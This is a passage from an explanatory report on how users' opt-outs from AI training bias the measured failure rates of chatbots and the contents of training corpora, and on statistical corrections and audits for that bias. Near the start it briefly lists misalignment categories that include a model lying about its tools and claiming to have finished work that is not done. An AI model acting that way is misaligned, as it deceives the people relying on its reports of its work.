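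The average error depends on which categories and models are included. The paper by Williams and colleagues covers three models, while Sheahan and Carroll's blog post covers five, so its averages are larger. "Misalignment" here means the categories about dishonesty and similar conduct, and excludes harmful content. For the misalignment categories, OpenAI normally lets the grader read the model's private reasoning, which outside researchers usually cannot see.

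| Conversations replayed | Categories | Models | Average error factor | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent ChatGPT | All | 3 | 1.75 | Williams and colleagues |
| WildChat | All | 3 | 2.44 | Williams and colleagues |
| WildChat | Misalignment | 3 | 2.5 | Williams and colleagues |
| WildChat, reasoning hidden from grader | Misalignment | 3 | 3.1 | Williams and colleagues |
| WildChat | Misalignment | 5 | 3.6 | Sheahan and Carroll |
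| WildChat, reasoning hidden from grader | Misalignment | 5 | 4.0 | Sheahan and Carroll |

WildChat's forecasts were worst in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agentic use, in which a model carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. These include lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that is not done. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the other 13, which is hard to reconcile with their averages. An error factor cannot be less than 1, so errors 37 times larger should average at least 37, but the average for all eight misalignment categories, six of them agentic, was 3.6. A few extreme ratios may explain the larger number. Forecasts for the agentic categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for chance in counts of rare events, so the evidence that WildChat did worse there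 is stronger than the evidence for how much worse.

WildChat contains little agentic work. About 67% of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. This gap matters for opt-outs because much agentic work probably happens in Codex, through the API or in business accounts, all of which the ChatGPT sample excludes. To simulate agentic coding, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI employees, who may use the tools differently from customers.

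The WildChat test cannot isolate the effect of consent. People in WildChat actively agreed to share their conversations, while many people in the ChatGPT sample may simply never have changed a setting. But the WildChat conversations are also two to three years older and took place on a different website with earlier models. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) also found many WildChat prompts with identical templates for jobs such as translation, which look more like a program's requests than a person's. Any of these differences could explain why WildChat gave worse forecasts than recent ChatGPT traffic, and some may have partly offset others.

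Sheahan and Carroll compared WildChat with ChatGPT conversations from users who allow training, so both samples come only from people who agreed or did not object. The fairly close match between them provides little evidence about people who refused.

Other public collections show how much the method of sharing can affect measured toxicity. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations for *SHARECHAT* from links that users of five chatbots had made public. They compared the share of toxic messages in this collection with published rates for WildChat and for LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains a million conversations with 25 models from a website where people could try them. All the rates in the table come from OpenAI's moderation tool.

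| Collection | How the conversations became available | Toxic user messages | Toxic chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Free access in return for sharing | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Use of a public test website | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| ShareChat | Links that users made public afterwards | 2.9% | 3.2% |

The rate for users' messages is twice as high in WildChat as in ShareChat. People who post a link have already seen the whole conversation and can leave out anything embarrassing, which would lower the rate. The collections also differ in date, language and chatbot, so the method of sharing may explain only part of the gap. Yan and colleagues point out that users who know researchers will read their chats may behave differently, and they consider links shared afterwards more authentic. But those links contain only what users wanted to show.

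*Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by 300 people. That is an average of about 460 each, which suggests that many of the donors were heavy users. Their conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 in WildChat, so a safety test based on WildChat could miss failures that appear only late in a long conversation.

Consent to publication may reduce the number of sensitive conversations in a collection, but it does not remove them all. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that some WildChat users shared personal and sensitive information even though they had agreed to make their chats public.

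These differences may affect the rankings of models less than the measured rates. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. The judge may have favoured OpenAI's models, though replacing it with an older OpenAI model hardly changed the order. Sheahan and Carroll suspect that both tests may mainly measure common failures, such as poor handling of uncertainty, so the agreement is weaker evidence about rare and dangerous ones.

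### Who turns training off

*Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025), a British survey, provides the most direct evidence on opt-outs by chatbot users. Of 211 people who used a chatbot at least monthly, 15 (7.1%) said they had opted out of training. Because the sample is small, the rate among similar users could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Only 61 people had known that they could opt out, so at most a quarter of those who knew had done so. About three quarters of respondents were not at all or only slightly concerned about companies training on their chats, and this worried them less than any of the other nine privacy scenarios in the survey.

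If opt-outs removed 7% of traffic from the data, and the model failed five times as often in that traffic as in the rest, the true failure rate would be 1.28 times the measured rate. But the share of users who opt out can differ from their share of traffic. If 7% of users opted out and each sent three times as many messages as other users, they would produce about 18% of the traffic, close to the 20% in the earlier example.

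It is unclear whether heavy users opt out more. In the British survey, people were more likely to opt out if they used several chatbots, used them for work, or were aged 35 to 44 rather than 25 to 34, but weekly users were less likely to opt out than monthly users. All these comparisons rest on the same 15 people, too few to estimate so many effects reliably. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, surveyed 267 American users and found that frequent users were more likely to manage their privacy settings, while demographics made little difference. They recruited through social media, friends and colleagues, and asked how likely people were to review or adjust their settings, not whether they had opted out of training.

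Some users who leave training on protect themselves in other ways. Malki and colleagues found that 31% had deleted chats and 27% had removed sensitive information from their prompts. A chat may be deleted before a developer can sample it, which biases the measured failure rate in the same way as an opt-out. Leaving a name or an illness out of a prompt doesn't bias the rate, because the logs still record the conversation that took place. But it makes the logs a poor guide to what people would ask if they trusted the chatbot more.

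Some users also misunderstand the setting. In the same survey, 36% thought that opting out would remove what a model had already learned from their chats, and 10% thought the company would keep training on their data anyway. People in that 10% have little reason to opt out even if they object to training, so leaving the setting on is poor evidence that a user is content with it.

More people might opt out if they knew that most chatbots train on conversations by default. In DuckDuckGo's June 2026 *Survey* of 1,944 American adults, 53% did not know, or were not sure, that this was the default, and 58% were uncomfortable with it. Among those who used AI, 32% had told it something they had kept from people such as a close friend or doctor. DuckDuckGo markets a private search engine and a private chatbot, so it benefits from such findings. It did not ask how many people had opted out, and many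 people who dislike a default never change it.

If opt-outs removed 58% of traffic and the model failed five times as often in that traffic as in the rest, the true failure rate would be 3.3 times the measured one. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because as opting out becomes normal, the people who do it become more like other users and their conversations are less likely to be unusually risky.

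Asking for consent can also change how people behave. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, distinguish three effects. People who agree to AI training may differ from those who refuse, knowing that training is taking place may change how people act, and reading the details may change their behaviour further. Only the first is nonresponse bias. Reweighting the sample to resemble all users would not undo the other two, because they affect what the remaining users write.

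### Who shares chats with researchers

Studies of data donation give some idea of what makes people willing to share, although agreeing to help a researcher differs from leaving a company's default in place. In *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026), people in Switzerland tried a chatbot about ballot initiatives and then decided whether to donate their data. The study found that trust in the institution mattered, while the design of the consent screen had little effect. Many participants regarded their anonymised questions as impersonal. People willing to share such questions might refuse to share questions about a pregnancy, so the result may not apply to the conversations that matter most for safety.

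When people decide whether to share their conversations, the purpose of the data may matter less than how researchers handle them. In *Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies*, Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg tested 864 hypothetical study designs. People's willingness to take part depended on who could see the data, how long researchers kept them and whether the data were anonymised. Using the conversations to train models did not reduce it. The studies were imaginary, and people may choose differently with their own chats.

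In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who revealed more about themselves to an AI companion were more likely to donate their chats. Donated conversations can therefore overstate sensitive use as well as understate it.

A better way to study refusers is to ask everyone the same survey questions before asking them to share their data, so that researchers know something about the people who say no. *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers?* (Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues, 2026) examines selection bias in this kind of linked survey and social media data. The same design would suit chatbot conversations, but results for tweets may not apply to them, because most tweets are already public, while a shared chat log may reveal things that nobody else has read.

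### People who never use chatbots

If a developer wants to know how often its chatbot failed last month, the target population includes users who opted out, even though they are absent from the logs. They had conversations in which the chatbot could fail, and the company's servers processed those conversations. People who have never used the chatbot are also absent from the logs, but they are not part of the target population because they had no conversations with it.

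Non-users matter when a developer uses today's logs to judge how safe a model will be for the whole public. Their absence from the logs is then a coverage error, which would remain even if every current user allowed training. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) cites a Pew Research Center finding that 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT as of June 2025. The share is probably lower now. S&P Global (2026) reported in April that 54% of American consumers had used generative AI tools, which leaves 46% who had not, though that question covered more products than ChatGPT.

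Zhou and colleagues interviewed 23 people who rarely or never used chatbots and surveyed 230 people, including 136 who rarely or never used them. In the survey, women were 30% less likely than men to be regular users, and rural residents were 40% less likely than city dwellers. Non-users were over four times as likely as regular users to name physical tasks among their three most important, and 60% more likely to name caring for others. Interviewees also wanted help with insurance, immigration and money. A wrong answer about a relative's care or an immigration deadline can do serious harm. Current logs may contain too few such questions for evaluators to measure how often a model gets them wrong.

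Several of these people said in interviews that they wanted to learn but found new technology difficult or had nobody to teach them. If newcomers produced a fifth of next year's traffic and the model failed twice as often with them as with current users, its overall failure rate would rise by 20% even if the model stayed the same, and replaying this year's conversations would not predict the increase.

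Paying people to write test conversations would not easily fill this gap either. Researchers often hire American online crowdworkers for such tasks, and Zhou and colleagues report that only 5% of them had never used a chatbot.

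## Can reweighting correct the bias?

Reweighting can correct a measured rate if the remaining conversations resemble the ones users withheld and the developer knows how many of each kind are missing. Other methods need less resemblance, but for rare failures they give either fragile estimates or ranges too wide to be useful. Correcting a training corpus is harder, because a model learns less each time it sees the same document. Reweighting also cannot restore a kind of text that is missing entirely.

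### What a weight restores

Suppose a corpus has 100 documents about an uncommon drug. Half are patients' first-person accounts, from forums that later opt out to protect their members, and the rest are commentary by doctors and journalists. After the forums opt out, a developer can restore the topic's share of the corpus by counting each remaining document twice, but this doesn't bring back the patients' accounts.

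| Documents about the drug | Before opt-outs | After opt-outs | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' accounts | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Commentary | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Reweighting restores the topic's original share of the corpus, but the corpus now has twice as much commentary as it had before anyone opted out, and still no patients' accounts. A developer who checked only the topic's share would wrongly conclude that reweighting had corrected the bias.

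If ten of the 50 patient accounts had remained in the data, and the developer could tell accounts from commentary, it could count each account five times and leave the weight of the commentary unchanged. This works if the ten patients resemble the other 40. If their forum stayed open to AI training because its members had only mild side effects, reweighting would overrepresent mild side effects. Reweighting also can't help if opt-outs remove every document about the drug, including the commentary.

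Reweighting can make a corpus worse if the categories are too broad. In the comparison of news sites by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 40% of reputable sites remain after opt-outs, compared with 91% of misinformation sites. If a developer gave every remaining site a weight of 2.14 to restore the original amount of news, misinformation sites would count for almost twice as much as before the opt-outs. Weights of 2.5 for reputable sites and 1.1 for misinformation sites would restore the original balance, but the developer would need an accuracy rating for every site.

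### Post-stratification and raking

Post-stratification is the simplest way to correct an estimate. The analyst divides the target population into groups, calculates the average for the remaining units in each group, and combines the averages according to the groups' true sizes:

```
estimate = sum over groups of (population share × average of remaining units)
```

Suppose 80% of a chatbot's conversations are short and 20% are long. The model fails in 5 of every 100,000 short conversations and 50 of every 100,000 long ones, so its true failure rate is 14 per 100,000. Users withhold 10% of the short conversations and 60% of the long ones, which removes a fifth of all conversations. The failure rate in the remainder is 9.5 per 100,000. Post-stratification weights each group's failure rate by its share of all conversations, which recovers the true rate: 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14.

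To reweight by conversation length, the company needs to know how many of the withheld conversations were long, but not what users wrote in them. It can probably count the long ones on its own servers, but an outside researcher usually cannot. For a web corpus, the groups to reweight might be combinations of language and hosting platform.

The correction also requires the data to be missing at random (MAR) within each group. If the model fails in 100 of every 100,000 withheld long conversations instead of 50, the true rate is 20 per 100,000, but post-stratification still gives 14.

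An analyst often knows the totals for several traits but not for their combinations. A company might know how many conversations were long and how many came from each country, but not how many long ones came from Brazil. Raking handles this by adjusting the weights to match the totals for length, then those for country, and repeating until both match. The final weight is a product:

```
weight = factor for length × factor for country
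```

Raking therefore cannot correct for Brazilians being unusually likely to withhold long conversations in particular.

Survey researchers have tested these methods on online polls of volunteers, which have a similar problem. Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (2018) compared adjusted estimates with 24 benchmarks. Even the most effective strategy removed only about 30% of the bias. The choice of variables mattered more than the method. Adding political variables to age, education, race and other basic demographics reduced the average bias by a further 1.4 percentage points. Pew also cites two earlier studies in which demographic weighting often barely reduced the bias and sometimes increased it.

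These tests were possible because reliable benchmarks existed. Takada and Izumi also used one to correct data from a Japanese employment agency, which covered less than 5% of job changers. People in the agency's data were better educated than job changers in the official statistics and younger, with an average age of 31 compared with about 40. Weighting by education alone would count each graduate as 0.44 people and each non-graduate as 3.1. Takada and Izumi used density ratio estimation, a machine-learning method that calculates such weights for many traits together. They learned the weights from the individual records behind the official statistics, which appear 6 to 13 months late, and applied them to the agency's current data.

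No government publishes statistics on what the web contains. A developer could use an older crawl as a benchmark, but the weights would be reliable only while the same kinds of sites kept opting out. When the shop platform Shoptet changed its default in 2026, weights for Czech sites would have gone out of date within weeks.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

With dozens of traits, many groups would be empty. Inverse-propensity weighting avoids this by estimating each unit's response propensity, the probability that it remains available, and dividing by it:

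```
estimate = sum(value / propensity) / sum(1 / propensity)
```

Both sums cover only the remaining units. In the chatbot example, short conversations have a propensity of 0.9 and a weight of 1.11, while long ones have a propensity of 0.4 and a weight of 2.5. The result is again 14, because with only two groups the method is equivalent to post-stratification.

To estimate the propensities, an analyst needs data on the same traits for units that opted out and units that stayed. This is feasible for websites, since anyone can read the robots.txt file of a site that opted out and look up the site's language, popularity and hosting platform. A chatbot company could use each account's country and subscription plan. The method fails if opting out also depends on something the model doesn't include, such as what the user was about to ask.

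Very small propensities also make weighted estimates less precise. On IdoSell, the Polish shop platform that blocks AI crawlers by default, only 5% of shops remain open to them, so each of these would get a weight of 20. Suppose a sample has 100 of these shops and 1,900 others with a weight of 1. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives about 363. The weighted average of all 2,000 shops would be roughly as precise as an unweighted average of 363, and it would depend heavily on 100 merchants who may have gone out of their way to unblock crawlers.

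Propensity weighting is more complex than raking but may not correct bias any better. In Pew Research Center's tests on opt-in polls, it was never more effective.

### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to predict the missing values. Doubly robust estimation combines this with propensity weighting:

```
estimate = average over all units of
           [prediction + (stayed / propensity) × (value − prediction)]
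```

Here "stayed" is 1 for a unit that stayed and 0 for one that left. The analyst predicts a value for every unit, including those that left, then uses the units that stayed to estimate how far off the predictions are. As with inverse-propensity weighting, the analyst needs to know the traits of every unit that left.

The result is correct in large samples if either the predictions or the propensities are right. Suppose the company wrongly predicts 5 failures per 100,000 for every conversation but has the right propensities. Reweighting the remaining long conversations corrects the error, and the estimate is 14. If the company instead wrongly uses a propensity of 0.8 for every conversation but correctly predicts 5 failures for short ones and 50 for long ones, it also gets 14. If it makes both mistakes, it gets 9.5, the same as with no correction.

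Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested several versions on simulated data in which both models were somewhat wrong. None did better than predicting the missing values by regression alone. The method still requires the data to be missing at random, as *Doubly robust Thompson sampling for linear payoffs* (2021) points out. A company that knows only the length of each withheld conversation would estimate a rate of 14 when the true rate is 20, however carefully it built both models.

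### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a method for data that are missing not at random (MNAR). It has one equation for the value and another for whether the unit stays:

```
value = a + b × traits + error 1
the unit stays if  c + d × traits + error 2 > 0
```

The errors represent everything the traits leave out. For a chatbot user, error 2 might include embarrassment about a conversation. If embarrassing conversations also go wrong more often, the two errors are correlated, and the remaining conversations give a misleading picture even of users with identical traits. Heckman showed that the average value of the remaining units is

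```
a + b × traits + ρ × σ × λ
```

where ρ is the correlation between the errors and σ is the standard deviation of error 1. The quantity λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends on how likely the unit was to stay. It is about 0.2 for a unit with a 90% chance of staying and 1.4 for one with a 20% chance. A unit that stayed against the odds probably had an unusually large error 2, so it needs a larger correction.

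An analyst first fits the second equation to all units, including those that left, and uses it to calculate λ for those that stayed. Adding λ to an ordinary regression on those that stayed then gives an estimate of ρ × σ. According to *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023), a nonzero ρ indicates that the data are missing not at random.

The estimate is most reliable when at least one variable affects whether a unit stays but not its value. Without such a variable, λ can be nearly a linear function of the traits already in the regression, which makes its effect hard to separate from theirs. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) notes that the estimates can then be poor and proposes models that do not need such a variable.

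For websites, platform defaults might provide a variable that affects whether text is included but not what it says. Shoptet's default affects whether a shop's text stays in a corpus that respects opt-outs, but probably has little effect on how the merchant describes products. However, different kinds of merchants may choose different platforms. A chatbot company could create a cleaner variable by showing the training setting more prominently to a random half of its users.

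Heckman's original model is also for normally distributed outcomes, as *Using Instruments for Selection to Adjust for Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization* (2022) explains, and requires the errors in its selection and outcome equations to be jointly normal. *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models* (2014) relaxes the normality requirement by using a distribution that allows more extreme values. A chatbot's failure is a yes-or-no outcome, which needs another version of the model. At 9.5 failures per 100,000 conversations, even a million conversations would contain only about 95 failures for estimating the correlation between the errors.

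### Who donated their chats with AI companions

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later version of *The Rise of AI Companions*, applied Heckman's model to donated chats. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and offered an extra $20 to those who donated chat logs. Of these users, 237 (21%) donated. Because everyone had answered the survey, the researchers could compare donors with non-donors. The table lists the traits that had a statistically significant effect on donation. A positive coefficient means that people with more of the trait were more likely to donate.

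| Trait | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Length of time using the service | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Being single | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.72 |
| Revealing personal matters to chatbots | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Intensity of use | −0.57 | −0.75 to −0.38 |
| Well-being | −0.19 | −0.32 to −0.07 |

The paper is inconsistent about intensity, which combines time spent chatting with emotional attachment to the chatbots. The main text describes donors as having higher intensity, but the table's caption links higher intensity to a lower likelihood of donating. The caption is right, since the coefficient and its whole confidence interval are negative. Each one-point rise in intensity lowered the odds of donating by about 43%, with the other traits held constant. A safety test based on these donated chats would include too few of the most attached users and too many people who confide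 in chatbots or have low well-being.

The selection equation in the Heckman model used only length of use, gender, age and relationship status. It left out intensity, self-disclosure and well-being, even though all three predicted donation. Every variable in the selection equation also appears in the model of well-being, so none is used to predict only donation. The correction therefore depends on the assumed distribution of the errors.

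The survey offers a partial check on the correction because it recorded intensity and well-being for all 1,131 people. In this full sample, more intense use was associated with higher well-being (coefficient 0.27, 0.19 to 0.35). In the Heckman model based on the donated chats, the coefficient was −0.08 (−0.27 to 0.12). If the correction had worked fully, the two should be similar. The models also measure companionship differently, but switching between two survey-based measures barely changed the intensity coefficient (0.27 and 0.29). The paper's main finding, that people who use chatbots for companionship have lower well-being, appears in both the full survey and the donated chats, so it doesn't depend on the correction.

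### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski took a different approach, which requires no assumption about why data are missing. Instead of estimating the missing values, an analyst calculates the result if they were all as low as possible, and again if they were all as high as possible. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the formula for ratings on a scale. For a yes-or-no failure, it becomes

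```
lowest possible rate  = available share × measured rate
highest possible rate = available share × measured rate + missing share
```

To calculate the bounds, the analyst needs to know only how many units are missing. The bounds can be informative for a trait common in a corpus. For example, if half of the remaining documents express an opinion and 8% of the original corpus is missing, then between 46% and 54% of the original documents expressed it.

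These bounds are nearly useless for rare failures. In the chatbot example, the measured rate is 9.5 per 100,000 and 20% of conversations are missing. The true rate could be as low as 7.6 per 100,000, if no withheld conversation contains a failure, or as high as 20,008 per 100,000, if all of them do. That upper limit is about 2,100 times the measured rate. Collecting more conversations from the same users wouldn't narrow the range, because its width always equals the missing share. The upper limit would fall to twice the measured rate only if no more than about 1 conversation in 10,500 were missing.

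A company can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much more often withheld conversations fail than the others. If they fail at most ten times as often, the upper limit is 26.6 per 100,000. But the company needs a basis for the factor of ten, such as a follow-up sample of people who opted out.

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong propose narrowing the range by having a language model rate how well every conversation went, including those for which the true outcome is missing. The ratings can be inaccurate, but among conversations with the same true outcome and other observed traits, they must be unrelated to whether the outcome is missing. In tests based on real customer-service dialogues, this method made the ranges about 89% narrower.

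In the chatbot example, a reduction of 89% would still leave a range of about 2,200 per 100,000, over 200 times the measured rate. The company would also need permission to run the scoring model on conversations that users had withheld from training. The method's main condition would fail if the model gave low ratings to any conversation about self-harm and users were more likely to withhold those conversations.

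### Repeating text in a training corpus

A weight of two in an average means counting a value twice. In training, it usually means showing the model the same document twice, and the second pass teaches it less than a new document would. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, express the value of repeated text as

```
effective text = unique text × [1 + c × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/c))]
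```

where r is the number of passes and c is a constant that they fit to experiments. If c were 10, for example, two passes would be worth 1.95 times the unique text, 20 passes would be worth 9.5 times, and no number of passes could be worth more than 11 times. Doubling the remaining text on a topic would therefore cost little, while repeating IdoSell's remaining shops 20 times would restore less than half of the lost value.

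Sedova and colleagues trained over 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful text, such as a little German with a lot of English. Under an earlier guideline, models could make about four passes over a corpus before the benefit faded. In the mixtures, the best number of passes over the scarce text was as high as 15 to 20, because the plentiful text kept supplying new material. Too many passes made the models worse at predicting new German text. Larger models got worse after fewer passes, but they still achieved better results than smaller ones.

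These findings suggest that a developer could make up for a large loss by repeating the remaining text. However, Sedova and colleagues made text scarce by keeping only part of a collection, then tested the models on other text from the same collection. That resembles a loss unrelated to content. In the uncommon drug example, repetition would make a model better at predicting commentary but would give it no patients' accounts to learn from.

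Adding similar text can work better than repeating the same text. In one experiment, models trained on a larger set of slightly lower-quality pages eventually outperformed models trained repeatedly on the top 1% of pages. By the same logic, a developer with too few patients' accounts of one drug might do better to add accounts of related drugs than to repeat the few that remain.

### Choosing a new mix of domains

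Developers already reweight their corpora, usually to raise test scores. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) built WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts pages into 24 topics and 24 formats. They trained 512 small models on different mixtures, used the results to predict which mixture would do best on two general tests, and trained a larger model on it. The larger model averaged 54.6% across nine tests, compared with 51.6% for a model trained on the original mixture.

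The labels could also help correct for opt-outs. A developer could count the pages in each combination of topic and format before and after removing sites that opt out, then weight the remaining pages to match the original counts. Because WebOrganizer separates personal blogs from news articles and essays by professional writers, the developer could compensate for the loss of a patient's blog by giving more weight to other personal blogs on the same topic, rather than to a journalist's essay.

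Even pages with the same topic and format labels can differ in important ways. Wettig and colleagues tested this with two quality filters. They gave a corpus the same mix of topics and formats that each filter would produce, but chose the pages within each combination at random. This reproduced 84% of one filter's benefit and only 35% of the other's. They point out that the labels do not capture factual errors, for example. If publishers of accurate health reporting opt out and publishers of inaccurate reporting do not, reweighting by topic and format will amplify the errors.

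WebOrganizer also has no way to fill an empty category. When a mixture calls for more pages of one kind than exist, the tool takes all of them and increases everything else. Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, instead set an explicit limit on repetition when choosing a mixture:

```
topic's share of training ≤ (maximum passes × available text) / total training text
```

Suppose a developer trains on 1 trillion tokens, has 2 billion tokens of health text, and repeats any text at most four times. Health text can then make up at most 0.8% of training. If opt-outs remove half of it, the maximum falls to 0.4%, and reaching 0.5% would require a fifth pass.

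Chen, Murray and colleagues developed this method for Olmo 3, an open language model. They also found a way to update a mixture with less computation when developers add, remove or revise part of the corpus. It kept 95% of the benefit of a full recalculation with 74% fewer trial models. This could be useful if opt-outs change every few months.

However, the method is tuned to improve results on 52 tests of mathematics, programming and common sense, so it would make up for a lost topic only if the topic helped with those tests. Relaxing the limit on repetition increased the share of software development and reduced that of literature. A developer worried about safety would have to add tests of the knowledge lost with the missing text, such as whether the model can recognise a false health claim.

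Results from small trial models may not carry over to full-scale training. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that data mixtures ranked in nearly the same order on models with at least 15 million parameters as on models with 1 billion. But *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that the importance of different domains can shift as the amount of training data grows.

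### Licensed and synthetic text

A developer can recover missing text by licensing it. In the drug example, suppose the patient forums license ten of their 50 accounts, chosen at random. The developer could use each one five times, well within the range that worked in Sedova and colleagues' experiments. These ten would represent the missing accounts on average, unlike ten accounts from a forum that never opted out.

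Real licences rarely cover a random selection of articles, because most are with large publishers. If a developer gave the licensed articles more weight to restore the original amount of newspaper text, it would replace the missing local papers with more national news, much as doubling replaced the patients' missing text with more commentary.

Developers can also use a language model to generate replacements. They can have it rephrase existing pages, which Sedova and colleagues mention as an alternative to repeating them. Rephrasing adds variety to the wording, but it doesn't turn commentary into patients' own accounts. A developer could instead ask a language model to invent those accounts, but the model would have to base them on what it had learned about such patients. If it was trained without the forums, it might mostly rewrite commentary in the first person.

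Survey research gives some idea of how this can go wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?*, Wang, Guo and McCarty (2026) used language models to fill in missing answers from a survey of 946 Florida residents about preparing for Hurricane Milton. In a test where whole blocks of answers were missing not at random, their best method had a slightly smaller typical error than the best conventional method (1.439 compared with 1.496), and its answers were on average only 0.121 too low.

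The small average hid larger errors in opposite directions for different groups. The language models consistently gave answers that were too low for people with at least two disadvantages, such as a low income and a disability. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which AI-generated answers exaggerated political and racial hostility about sevenfold, and another in which such answers leaned toward socially acceptable views on sensitive topics. Invented accounts of self-harm or abuse could have the same faults, and a developer could not detect those faults without some real accounts for comparison.

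## What can an audit of the missing text establish?

An audit can measure how withheld text differs from the text that remains. A developer cannot learn this by reweighting the remaining text. Websites are fairly easy to audit, because people can still read most of the pages that owners withhold from training. Private chats are harder to audit, because either users who opted out of training have to agree to an evaluation, or the company has to count failures without anyone reading the conversations.

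### Going back to people who refused

In 1946 the American statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed a way to remove nonresponse bias from a postal survey. Once the questionnaires are in, the survey organisation draws a random sample of the people who did not answer and sends interviewers to them. It then combines the two groups:

```
estimate = share who answered × their average
         + share who did not × average in the follow-up sample
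```

Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) point out in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* that a follow-up sample gives unbiased estimates only if everyone in it answers, which they consider unrealistic today. If some people refuse again, the analyst has to assume that they resemble those who answered the follow-up.

A survey of nurses came close to the ideal. Smith (2009), in *Double Sample to Minimize Bias Due to Non-response in a Mail Survey*, reports that only 27% of about 100,000 nurses in California and 39% of about 65,000 in Pennsylvania answered at first. The researchers then offered money and a shorter questionnaire to 1,300 of those who had not, and 91% replied. These are some of the results for California:

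| Question | Answered at first | Answered the follow-up | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 6.0% | 10.6% | 9.4% |
| Filipino | 10.0% | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| Feels used up after work (1 to 7) | 4.19 | 4.04 | 4.08 |
| Rating of own hospital (1 to 4) | 2.18 | 2.18 | 2.18 |

The nurses who answered only after a follow-up differed in sex and national origin from those who answered the first time, but they rated their hospitals the same. The follow-up made the estimate of hospital ratings less precise because it gave a few hundred nurses most of the weight. But without it, the researchers would not have known that the ratings needed no correction.

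With a fixed budget, pursuing a small follow-up sample persistently is better than contacting a large one once or twice. In simulations with real business data, Neusy and colleagues found that this gave close to the smallest error. Statistics agencies still use the approach. *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys* (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, 2024) describes how the Canadian Social Survey limited its follow-up telephone calls to a random subsample.

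### A follow-up sample of websites

An auditor of websites first needs a sampling frame that includes sites that opt out. Lists from Common Crawl are a poor choice. According to Lawenda, they cover only 13% of registered domains in Germany and 31% in Poland, and his sample from the Slovak registry showed that they omit many sites that opt out. Where a registry publishes its domains, the auditor can use that list. Elsewhere, the auditor could reasonably combine domains from crawls made before August 2023, when few sites blocked AI crawlers, with newer domains found through links.

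A few large publishers hold much of the withheld text, so an auditor could sample refusing sites the way business surveys usually sample firms, by including every large one and a random selection of small ones. The auditor could then pick pages at random within each site and record whether the platform or the owner set the refusal. Without that record, thousands of online shops that refuse by default could obscure what a few forums for patients have in common.

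Readers would then label these pages, mixed with pages from sites that stayed in the corpus, without knowing which were which. They could record whether a page is a first-person account, whether its health claims are accurate, and whether it contains abuse or responds to it. The auditor should also search the remaining corpus for copies, since an article that is still there under another site is not missing.

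In the earlier example, opt-outs remove 8 million of 100 million documents, including 1 million on a rare topic, and the topic's share falls from 2% to 1.09%. If the auditor reads 400 of the removed documents, about 50 of them (12.5%) will be on the topic, and the combined estimate is 0.92 × 1.09% + 0.08 × 12.5%, or 2%. The margin of error is about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with an error of 0.91 percentage points from counting only the 92 million remaining documents.

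This works because nearly every sampled page is publicly available. The exceptions are pages behind a login or paywall, which the auditor should report as missing. Readers can open the other pages as any visitor would, label them, then keep the labels and delete the text. Lawenda published his data in a similar way, leaving out the sites' raw text and replacing the domain names in the registry sample with codes.

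### A follow-up sample of chats

A chatbot company already has a complete sampling frame, because its systems process every conversation. It could pick withheld conversations at random and ask each user to let independent reviewers grade that one conversation, with a promise not to train on it. A request made after the conversation cannot have influenced what the user wrote. The company would have to ask quickly, because some providers delete withheld conversations within days.

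Success depends on who agrees as well as how many. *Indicators for the representativeness of survey response* (Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem, 2009) compares two follow-ups of a Dutch labour survey, each with 775 households that had refused or that nobody had reached. In one, some of the survey's best interviewers visited with the full questionnaire and could offer incentives. In the other, households got a questionnaire that took one to three minutes. About two fifths answered in each case. The visits made the respondents more representative, while the short questionnaire brought in "more of the same". A one-click request to chatbot users might likewise attract mainly people who had no strong objection.

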